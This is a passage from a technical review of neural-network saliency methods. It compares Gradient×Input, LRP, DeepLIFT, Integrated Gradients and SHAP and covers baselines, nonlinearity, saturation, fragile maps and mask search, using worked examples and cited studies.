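- LRP, in its common form: h(z)/z
- DeepLIFT, with its standard rule: (h(z) − h(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input when the network runs on the baseline

For a rectified linear unit, h(z)/z and the derivative of h are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. LRP and Gradient×Input therefore give the same scores on networks whose only nonlinear units are rectified linear units. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no bias terms, but the original proof doesn't need it, because this form of LRP assigns part of the score to the biases.

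DeepLIFT does need the network to have no biases. Without them, a baseline of zero produces zero at every unit, so DeepLIFT's ratio also reduces to h(z)/z. Integrated Gradients then gives the same map. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every unit and leaves the same units switched on, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to x. All four methods therefore agree on every input to a bias-free network of rectified linear units, even a deep one.

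Even more methods give the same scores when the model is linear. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) extends Ancona's result to SmoothGrad, if its scores are multiplied by the input, but excludes Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. The proof covers the common form of LRP but not the version used in the paper's experiments, which gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones.

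On nonlinear models, the methods have to give different scores. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n, which holds if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in the model's output when all n are removed together. Occlusion has this property for n = 1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients has it when n is the total number of features. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so no pair of scores can match both the single removals and the joint removal. Occlusion gives (1, 1), which matches the single removals, and Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½), which matches the joint removal.

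Multiplication between signals may help explain why agreement varies so much between networks. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT closely approximates Integrated Gradients in many networks but diverges from it in an LSTM, whose gates multiply signals together. However, Neely and colleagues found that, on short film reviews, the same two methods agreed well for an LSTM and hardly at all for a transformer. Transformers also multiply signals, so multiplication could contribute to the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the two studies found such different results for LSTMs.

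### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines?

Koenen and Wright argue that baselines are the main cause. They start from data in which every feature has a known, separate effect:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ and X₂ follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on 2,000 examples and sorted the methods into four groups by what the scores measure:

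- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure slopes.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as Gradient×Input and LRP, measure amounts from a built-in reference point, usually zero.
- Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, measure amounts from a baseline that the user chooses.
- Shapley-based methods, such as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, average over many baselines drawn from the data.

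Suppose a network has learned the formula perfectly and receives the input (0.5, 2, 1.2, 1), in which X₂ has exactly its average value.

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | X₃ |
| Gradient×Input | 0.5 | 2 | 2.88 | 1 | X₃ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 1 | X₂ |
| Integrated Gradients, mean baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.6 | X₃ |
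| Average over baselines from the data | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.6 | X₄ |

Changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean lowers X₂'s score from 2 to 0 and its rank from first to last.

Koenen and Wright then ran larger simulations to check whether the methods track true effects. The outcome was the sum of 12 features' separate effects, plus noise. Numerical features had linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, and some runs used categorical features instead. For each setting, they trained 200 networks with layers of up to 256 units. They scored each method by correlating each feature's true effect with its saliency score across 1,000 test inputs.

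The gradient and SmoothGrad did badly, as expected, because they measure slopes. Most of the other methods tracked linear effects well and agreed when Koenen and Wright standardised the numerical features. Standardising moves each feature's average to zero, which makes a zero baseline the same as a mean baseline. Without standardising, methods tied to a zero baseline became less accurate, especially on nonlinear effects, and using the mean as the baseline restored much of their accuracy. Gradient×Input still did poorly on nonlinear effects. Koenen and Wright conclude from these results that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

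Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that methods agree on which inputs give X₂ a high score. Correlation ignores any constant added to a feature's scores and any positive factor that multiplies them, so it can't show whether methods agree on the order of features within one input, which is what Krishna and colleagues measured. A shift in the baseline can connect the two findings, as the table shows for X₂, but it can't explain everything the correlation hides. Gradient×Input and the first version of Integrated Gradients both use a baseline of zero, yet Gradient×Input gives X₃ a score of 2x₃², twice its true contribution from zero. This score correlates perfectly with the true contribution, but the doubling is enough to move X₃ above X₂ in the table.

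The simulations also contain no interactions or correlated features, and all the networks are plain ones trained on synthetic tabular data, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge. The lack of interactions matters most here. When effects add up, fixing the baseline leaves one natural answer for how much each feature contributed, but with the product x₁x₂, occlusion and Integrated Gradients disagree even when they share a baseline. Koenen and Wright also compare the attributions with the process that generated the data, which the networks learned imperfectly. The networks explained 57 to 60 per cent of the variance in the outcome on discontinuous effects, so a low correlation there could reflect the network's errors, the method's or both.

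A baseline can also change without anyone choosing a new one. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the biases in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift:

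b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here m is the constant added to the input, in this case −1 for every pixel. The two networks have the same weights and make the same prediction for every image. Their gradients are also the same, so the plain gradient maps were identical, but Gradient×Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks.

The linear model from the first section shows why. Its input was (1, 4) and its score was 3x₁ + x₂ = 7. If we subtract 1 from each feature and add 4 to the formula to compensate, the input becomes (0, 3) and the score is still 7, but Gradient×Input changes from (3, 4) to (0, 3). Zero in the new coding stands for 1 in the old one, so the shift has implicitly changed the method's baseline. In the digit example, recoding changed the baseline from black to white.

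When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a constant, Integrated Gradients still gave matching maps if the baseline was a black image, defined by the lowest pixel value in each dataset. The maps no longer matched when the researchers shifted the images by a checkered pattern, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black one. They also designed a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the map for a digit.

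They take these failures as evidence that the methods are unreliable, and propose that a map should not change when a transformation does not change the model's predictions. However, Integrated Gradients passes this test for any constant shift if the baseline moves with the data, since x − x′ and every point on the path then stay the same relative to the network. The problem comes from treating "zero" or "the darkest value" as if it had a fixed meaning. This is still a serious problem in practice, because someone who receives a trained network and a preprocessed dataset may not know what an input of zero represents.

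### Does disagreement show that some method is unfaithful?

Two faithful maps can disagree, as they did for the linear model. Disagreement proves an error in at least one map only if both maps estimate the same quantity.

Published advice on choosing a method depends on the quantity the method is meant to measure. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME because these recover the weights of a linear model. Koenen and Wright call the gradient and SmoothGrad unsuitable for measuring contributions because they do not recover weight times value. But in another of Koenen and Wright's simulations, where the task was to identify the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome, the gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and for categories. Methods with a mean baseline did noticeably worse.

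Wang and colleagues found a similar split in image classification. They distinguish necessary features, whose removal lowers the model's score, from sufficient features, which can produce the score without the rest. If a model computes the larger of x₁ and x₂ and both equal 1, each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. On 9,600 photographs, DeepLIFT was relatively good at ranking necessary pixels and Grad-CAM at ranking sufficient ones, but no method did best on every measure. A network will miss stop signs without poles if it treats the pole as necessary, and may report signs that aren't there if it treats the pole as sufficient.

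Methods often disagree because they measure different things, but this explanation can be used to defend any map. If a map counts as faithful to whatever its formula computes, no map can be unfaithful. The explanation is useful only when someone can say what the score measures before looking at the map, and when that is what the user wanted to know. Even then, the methods' results may be poor. In the account by Han and colleagues, every method finds the best linear fit for its neighbourhood, but that fit may still be poor if the function is very uneven.

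According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, path from the baseline to the input, distribution of altered inputs and value function, which defines the model score when some features are absent. Even two versions of SHAP can use different value functions. One fills in missing features with values from other rows of the data, whatever the known features are, while another uses only values that are typical given the known features. The two generally match only if the features are independent.

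In practice they suggest four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same model output and score the same features, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks turn up no difference that could explain it.

Many of the comparisons in the previous section fail these checks. The gradient and KernelSHAP measure different quantities, and on photographs Krishna and colleagues computed some maps over regions and others over pixels. The two versions of SHAP that Neely and colleagues compared come closer to passing, since both aim to approximate Shapley values. If both used the same reference inputs, their low agreement (an average τ of 0.28) means that at least one was a poor approximation.

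Taken literally, though, these conditions are too strict. Two methods that share every one of these choices are nearly the same method, so any remaining disagreement is likely to be numerical error. When two methods differ in one known respect, we can sometimes learn about the model from their disagreement. If the features' effects add up, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with the same baseline must agree, even if the individual effects are curved. If they disagree by more than numerical error, the model contains an interaction. Similarly, if Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline disagree, the gradient must change somewhere between zero and the input. These comparisons require changing one choice at a time, which the usual practice of running several popular methods side by side does not do.

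## When does a linear explanation mislead?

The gradient of a nonlinear model varies from one input to the next, but a gradient map records it at only one input. How much this matters depends on the rest of the Taylor expansion. If each feature i changes by an amount hᵢ, the model score becomes

f(x + h) = f(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢhⱼ · Hᵢⱼ + higher-order terms

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Its diagonal entries measure how the slope of f along a feature changes as that feature changes, and its off-diagonal entries measure how that slope changes with another feature. The gradient predicts the effect of a change well only when the second-order and higher terms are small compared with the linear terms.

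Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the gradient on exactly these terms. They define the error of a list of scores φ as

e(h) = f(x + h) − f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢφᵢ

and prove that, for a differentiable model, the gradient is the only list whose error shrinks faster than the step h. They conclude that it should be the method of choice for differentiable models of continuous data. But the theorem is about steps that shrink to nothing, and it doesn't say how large a step can be before the prediction fails.

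A linear explanation may hold only over a short distance from the input. For example, an anomaly detector might compute the probability σ(x²), where σ is the logistic function, so that values further from zero in either direction get a higher anomaly probability. At x = −0.5, the probability is 0.56 and the gradient is negative. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.5, but raising it further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. The closer the input is to zero, the smaller the range over which even the sign of the gradient is right. Health data can behave like this, since being underweight or overweight can raise a predicted risk.

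### Two functions worked by hand

The function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) rises until the features sum to 1 and is flat from there on. The product x₁x₂ never flattens, but the effect of each feature depends on the other. With a baseline of zero, the standard methods give these scores:

| Method | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) | x₁x₂ at (3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0.1, 3) |
| Gradient×Input | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |
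| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.15, 0.15) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.15, 0.15) |
| Change in model score from the baseline | 1 | 0.3 |

Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network that computes the first function to show how gradients and occlusion fail. The zeros correctly describe the effect of slightly changing or deleting one feature at (1, 1), because the other feature is enough to keep the score at 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5 because each slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The Shapley value is also 0.5 because whichever feature is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. Under both methods, the attributions correctly add up to the full point that the features produce together. But a reader could easily take 0.5 to mean that deleting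 x₁ would halve the score.

For the product, the gradient correctly shows that a small increase in x₂ raises the score 30 times as much as the same increase in x₁. Occlusion correctly shows that deleting either feature loses the whole 0.3. Gradient×Input gives the same numbers, but its scores sum to 0.6, twice the output. The Taylor expansion, which is exact here, shows where the surplus comes from:

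f(3 + h₁, 0.1 + h₂) = 0.3 + 0.1h₁ + 3h₂ + h₁h₂

Returning to the baseline is a step of h = (−3, −0.1). The linear terms sum to −0.6 and the last term adds 0.3, so the output falls by 0.3. Gradient×Input leaves out the last term, which fits Koenen and Wright's finding that the method degrades on nonlinear effects. Integrated Gradients gets the correct total by assigning 0.15 to each feature, although neither feature has any effect without the other.

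No list with one score per feature can show that two features act jointly. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same map for three very different models:

| Model | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Model score after deleting x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

In the first model either feature is enough, in the second each feature works separately, and in the third both are needed. Telling these models apart requires scores for pairs of features, which Potyka and colleagues suggest reading from the Hessian. Scoring pairs makes the explanation much longer, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and about 11 billion pairs.

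### Saturation in image classifiers

A real network's class score can saturate well before the end of the path from a baseline to the input. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this by scaling up 2,500 ImageNet photographs from a baseline of zero and tracking the pre-softmax score for each photograph's class. On average, Inception-v3 had made 90 per cent of the total change by 28 per cent of the way along the path. ResNet-50 reached the same level at 38 per cent and VGG-19 at 49 per cent. The plain gradient is computed at the end of the path, where the score barely changes.

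Miglani and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients only partly avoids this problem, although it averages gradients over the whole path. They split the path at the point where 90 per cent of the change in the score had occurred and computed a map for each part. The map for the second, saturated part was about 2.5 times as large as the first part's on Inception-v3, and about 1.75 times as large on the other two networks. This is compatible with completeness because large positive and negative values in a map can nearly cancel in the sum. The two maps also differed, with an average cosine similarity between 0.26 and 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. The full map was closer to the saturated part's map than to the first part's.

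Dropping the saturated part gave maps that did better on a removal test and changed less under small noise. The gains over the full map were modest, and the percentages may not carry over to current models because the three networks date from 2014 and 2015. The mechanism is more general and can also distort attributions to a language model's internal activations.

The choice of model score can add further saturation. A probability p flattens as it approaches 1, and its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of σ(x₁ + x₂) with a zero baseline, where the output can rise by at most 0.5. DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 0.5 at (50, 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100), although x₁ has doubled, because the two features now split the 0.5 equally. Explaining the value before the sigmoid or softmax avoids this saturation.

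### Cancellation and thresholds

Features can also cancel each other inside a network. Shrikumar and colleagues built min(x₁, x₂) from one rectified linear unit:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 3) the score is 1, and x₂ outweighs x₁ inside the unit, which keeps it switched off. The gradient is (1, 0) there and along the whole line from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients also gives all the credit to x₁. But deleting x₂ lowers the score from 1 to 0. Shapley values give each feature 0.5 because they also consider inputs with only one feature present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". That is fair if the goal is to divide credit, but (1, 0) would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the prediction depends on x₂.

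Shrikumar and colleagues tested saliency methods on a network that classified simulated DNA sequences. One of its tasks was to recognise sequences containing two short patterns, TAL1 and GATA1, so both mattered. They found that Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with its standard rule occasionally gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or below. A second DeepLIFT rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, corrected the error when applied in the fully connected layer.

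A threshold can make Gradient×Input scores jump. Consider a rectified linear unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). As x rises past 10, its score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, even though the output barely changes. (The remaining −10 is assigned to the bias, which a saliency map does not show.) In the same DNA experiment, the network's Gradient×Input scores jumped once a pattern match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished moderate matches from excellent ones. As a result, the method could give weak matches too much importance.

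### Fragile and manipulable maps

Where the model's gradient changes quickly, a tiny change to the input can change the whole saliency map. To a first approximation, adding δ to the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the model's output with respect to the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses this to explain why inputs with many features are vulnerable. In a model g(w·x), shifting every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If d equal weights form a vector of length 1, that sum is √d, so many imperceptible shifts can add up to a large change in w·x. In this simple model, though, every feature's gradient changes by the same factor, so the features' ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several units with different weights, which any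 deep network has.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a fixed amount too small to notice. For each method, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so a person looking at the heatmap might not have noticed. Changes designed to alter the maps had a more visible effect. In a picture of a trailer truck, such a change moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted class. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

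Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing in advance what the map should look like. For each of six methods, they adjusted the pixels of 100 images by gradient descent until each image's map resembled that of an unrelated image. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs changed by only about a thousandth. They could also make a map display a sentence saying that it had been manipulated.

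Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same model score form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. The gradient's direction therefore changes wherever the surface bends, even though the score stays the same. They proved that the direction turns by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. In networks of rectified linear units, the surface has kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. Replacing each unit with a smooth softplus unit rounds off the kinks and tightens the bound. They recommend doing this only when computing the saliency map, so that the predictions stay the same. Methods that don't use gradients can mislead too. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while LIME and KernelSHAP produced harmless-looking explanations.

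Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from their results that the methods are broken. A gradient map gives the correct slopes for both the original image and the altered one, and those slopes differ. Potyka and colleagues agree that scores should be stable only where the model is. This is a good defence of the gradient as a list of slopes, but it implies that the list may not hold for an image that looks identical. A doctor or an auditor usually wants to know what the network relies on in images of this kind, and a map that changes with invisible noise cannot show that.

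More recent work tries to make the network less curved. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for the small change to each image that turned the gradient map furthest while keeping the output nearly constant. Their measure is 0 if the map keeps its direction and close to 2 if it reverses. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the measure averaged 0.61 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.11 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. These figures correspond to turns of about 35 and 6 degrees if the output stays the same. The results varied widely between images, especially for ResNet-50.

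Mehrpanah and colleagues reduced the ResNet-50 figure to 0.10 just by training with a larger learning rate, which steers training towards flatter solutions. Accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. An explicit penalty on the input gradient did about as well (0.11) but made training roughly four times slower. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, reached 0.21. The networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset, so it is unclear how much a larger learning rate would help at full scale. The larger learning rate also did not reliably stabilise maps made from the transformer's attention weights.

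One of their comparisons raises a problem for the softplus remedy. When they replaced the units of a trained ResNet-50 with smooth ones, the maps became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the original network for predictions, but their map describes the smoothed network. If the two networks behave this differently, the map may be stable without being faithful to the original network.

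Retraining can also produce a cleaner saliency map, but that map describes the retrained network and adds no information about the original one. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps for two kinds of ResNet-50. The map is noisy after ordinary training and sparse after adversarial training, which acts like a penalty that pushes many gradients towards zero. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that improvements of this kind also come without guarantees, and proposes a method that certifies individual pixels of a map.

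### How to measure nonlinearity at a given input

The most direct check is to measure the error of the predicted change, e(h), which needs one extra run of the model for each step. For x₁x₂ at (3, 0.1), raising both features by 0.1 changes the score by 0.32, and the gradient predicts 0.31, an error of 3 per cent. Raising both by 1 changes the score by 4.1, but the same gradient predicts 3.1, an error of 24 per cent.

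A test of a linear explanation has to use steps as large as the changes someone cares about. For example, the gradient of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) is zero at (1, 1), so it correctly predicts that small steps won't change the score. But it also predicts no change when both features go to zero, and the score then falls by 1.

Another check is to plot the model score and the size of the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, as Miglani and colleagues advise for users of Integrated Gradients. This would show the saturation in min(x₁ + x₂, 1), whose slopes drop from 1 to 0 halfway. It would miss the cancellation in min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), because the gradient is constant along that path and the function looks linear. Deleting x₂ alone reveals the cancellation. A path check should therefore be combined with some single-feature and joint deletions, though these can produce off-distribution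 inputs.

Curvature can fail completely as a measure of when a linear explanation misleads, even for common networks. With rectified linear units, the pre-softmax value is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The computed curvature can therefore be zero even when there is a kink right next to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the logarithm of the probability, which curves even when the pre-softmax values do not. Smooth activations make curvature easier to use. For a single smooth unit, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) bounds the change in the gradient map using the unit's curvature and the size of its weights. The corresponding bound for Integrated Gradients also grows with the distance from the baseline.

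Many researchers skip the model and measure the map's stability directly. *FRInGe* (2026) reports a score called Max Sensitivity, the largest change in the map relative to the size of the noise that caused it:

MaxSens(x) = maxₘ ‖φ̂(x + δₘ) − φ̂(x)‖ / ‖δₘ‖

Here φ̂ is the map scaled to length 1, and each δₘ is random noise of at most 0.02 per input value. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The maximum is over only ten random samples, so it can be far below the worst case that a deliberate attack would find.

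A map can be stable without being faithful, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also argue that noise tests don't separate the method's weaknesses from the network's. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the copies, so there was no reason to expect the same map. They propose comparing maps only between images that look alike and have similar pre-softmax values, and they generate these images with a separate network. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained classifiers, while an older measure did not.

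Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input showed the reverse. They wonder whether stability and fidelity trade off. The evidence for a tradeoff is weak, because their fidelity measure checks whether the summed scores of a set of features match the drop in the output when those features are removed. SmoothGrad's scores are slopes rather than amounts of output, so their sum need not match that drop.

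### When is the tangent good enough?

The gradient is reliable for input changes small enough to keep the measured error small. In a network of rectified linear units, it is exact until the input crosses a kink, but the results with random noise suggest that the nearest kinks can be very close to the input in image classifiers.

For some models, the gradient also supports conclusions far from the input where it was computed. In logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features by weight at every input, because the logistic curve multiplies all the slopes by the same factor. Potyka and colleagues prove that if a model's output never falls, or never rises, as a feature increases, a non-zero gradient for that feature has the right sign for changes of any size. Even in such a model, a zero gradient doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. For example, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) never falls as either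 feature increases, but its gradient is zero at (1, 1).

A linear explanation may be enough for simple tasks. When Shrikumar and colleagues used saliency maps to choose which pixels to erase from handwritten digits, Gradient×Input did about as well as Integrated Gradients. They took this as a sign that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on that dataset.

Whether a linear explanation misleads can vary from one photograph to the next. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) altered images step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class. At each step they recomputed the gradient, blurred the pixels where it was small and pushed the others in its direction. For some images the probability approached 100 per cent almost immediately. They took this to mean that the first gradient was sufficient. Other images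 reached that level only after 50 or 75 per cent of the image was blurred. The starting probability did not predict how much blurring an image needed. A picture that began at 0.06 per cent for "whistle" needed 5 to 10 per cent, while one that began at 0.01 per cent for "Border collie" needed 50 to 75 per cent.

Rosenzweig and colleagues link the late cases to nonlinearity, but they also say that blurring works by destroying the evidence for competing classes, and a picture could contain a lot of such evidence even for a nearly linear model. Their comparison with a second run that keeps using the original gradient is a better indicator of nonlinearity. The two runs otherwise follow the same procedure, so any difference between them must come from changes in the gradient along the way.

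## What do nonlinear saliency methods do differently?

Nonlinear saliency methods use information from other inputs as well as the original one. Some recompute the gradient as they change the input, or average it along a path. Others search for a mask or score combinations of features.

### Recomputing the gradient

The previous section outlined the method of Rosenzweig and colleagues. In full, its steps are:

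1. Compute the gradient of that class's output with respect to every pixel.
2. Take the length of each pixel's gradient across the three colour channels as its sensitivity.
3. Blur the pixels whose sensitivity is below a threshold L.
4. Push the remaining pixels a small distance along the gradient, and clip any values outside the valid colour range.
5. Recompute the gradient on the altered image and repeat.

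In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(B_L(xₜ) + h · g(xₜ), 0, 1)

where g(xₜ) is the gradient at the current image, B_L blurs the insensitive pixels and h is the step size. (The published code adds the gradient to the blurred pixels too, but it is small there.)

This process generally doesn't converge, because it cannot sharpen a pixel again after blurring it by mistake. Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore go back along the path and keep the image with the highest class probability. They then paint its blurred pixels white to produce the saliency map. During the search, they blur pixels rather than blanking them out, because blank areas add information of their own. When they blanked out more than about 20 per cent of an image, the networks tended to classify it as something like a puzzle piece, whatever it showed.

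If the method reuses the first gradient at every step, the ranking of the pixels never changes, so the result is an ordinary gradient map cut off at some threshold. A difference between this linear run and the normal one indicates nonlinearity, but not necessarily near the original image, since the difference can build up after half the picture is blurred.

The softmax can also cause part of the gap. If the output is a probability p_c, its gradient is

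∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x)

where zₖ is the pre-softmax value of class k. Even if every zₖ were linear, this gradient would change direction as the probabilities changed. Explaining z_c instead would remove this effect.

### How strong is the evidence for this method?

Rosenzweig and colleagues ran the method on five ImageNet networks: VGG16, ResNet50, MobileNet, InceptionV3 and Xception. They show maps for the two most probable classes in each of eight images, all classified by Xception. The method raised the predicted probability of some classes from about 0.01 per cent to over 95 per cent.

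In one photograph of two dogs, Xception assigned a probability of 99.98 per cent to English springer and 0.01 per cent to Border collie. The linear maps for both classes highlighted both dogs about equally. With 95 per cent of the pixels masked, the nonlinear map for springer kept the dog at the front, and the map for collie kept the dog at the back. The researchers thought the dog at the back was probably a springer too, but a faithful map should show the network's mistakes. In a photograph of a hummingbird on a feeder, the second most likely class was "whistle". The linear map for whistle included the bird and the feeder, while the nonlinear map kept only the feeder.

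Grad-CAM did about as well as the nonlinear method on the hummingbird image. On the image of the dogs, it highlighted the front dog for "springer" but both dogs for "collie". Rosenzweig and colleagues found no meaningful explanation of the runner-up classes in the SmoothGrad or occlusion maps.

Their only numerical check was to blur the pixels that the nonlinear maps selected and measure the class probability again. The probability fell for 14 of the 16 classes but rose for swimming trunks and goldfish, which they suggest don't depend on fine detail. Both classes had also ranked second, behind ice lolly and tench, so blurring may have weakened the top class more. They don't report the same check for the linear maps, so it cannot show that the nonlinear maps are better. The study shows that recomputing the gradient can change a map, but it used few images and mostly visual comparisons, so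 it gives little evidence that the new map is more faithful.

### Does gradient ascent find evidence or create it?

The collie map describes an image that the method altered to favour "Border collie". It shows which dog the method could most easily make the network classify as a collie, which may not be the dog that produced the original 0.01 per cent. Adversarial attacks work similarly, using gradients to add faint noise that makes a network misclassify an image. Rosenzweig and colleagues report that pushing pixels without blurring others added little to the class probability, but this doesn't rule out an adversarial effect when the two steps are combined.

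Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, tested gradient ascent without blurring. On ResNet-50, its changes to photographs mostly looked like adversarial noise. They also compared five steps of ascent with a single gradient on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ascent scored better on two faithfulness measures and worse on a third, and its maps were less stable and less concentrated on the correct part of the image. So recomputing the gradient at each step does not reliably improve a map.

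One alternative replaces the gradient with a "pullback". Ignoring biases, a network's output for an input x can be written as W(x)x, where W(x) is a matrix of effective weights that depends on x. The pullback for a class is that class's row of W(x). Unlike the gradient, it ignores how W(x) changes with the input. For a smooth unit h(z) = z·σ(z), the pullback uses the factor σ(z). This equals h(z)/z, the factor used in the common form of LRP. The gradient has an extra term, z·σ′(z).

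For rectified linear units, the pullback and the gradient are the same. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the units' on/off switches during the backward pass, so that units with inputs just below zero still contribute a little. This leaves the forward pass, and so the prediction, unchanged. The softened map is no longer a derivative of the network's function, so it needs separate evidence of faithfulness.

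Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened them in seven and was inconclusive in seven. The comparisons covered four methods, three networks (ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer) and five measures. The gains were most consistent for pullback ascent, which improved on gradient ascent in 14 of 15 comparisons. Pullback ascent recomputes the pullback after each step and usually takes five steps, each requiring roughly one backward pass. Its infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict the effect of altering the input, was 2.8 to 5.5 times lower than that of gradient ascent. But recomputing the pullback added little on ResNet-50, where infidelity was 83.3 for the plain gradient, 6.0 for a single softened pullback and 5.4 for pullback ascent.

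However, pullback ascent can also create evidence for a class that is absent from the image. When Satkiewicz and colleagues applied it to photographs without ostriches and chose the class "ostrich", it added necks, eyes and beaks. These features may show what the network associates with ostriches, but they cannot show what produced the original prediction. A useful control for any ascent method is to run it for a class that is clearly absent. If the resulting map looks just as convincing, the method is probably creating the evidence.

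### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, allow the search to delete parts of an image but not to enhance them. Each pixel u gets a mask value mᵤ between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and the search minimises

λ · Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + f(x with mask m applied)

The first term penalises large deletions, and the second is the class probability after deletion. The result is a small region whose removal sharply lowers that probability. A variant searches for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is deleted. Deleting a region can mean blurring it, filling it with a constant colour or adding noise to it.

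A mask can capture joint effects that single deletions miss. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), deleting either feature changes nothing, but a search with a small λ can find that deleting both lowers the score from 1 to 0. A search that starts with both features kept would get stuck, because the gradient is zero there. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a circular mask that already suppresses the class. They use 300 iterations per image, so the method takes far more computation than a single gradient.

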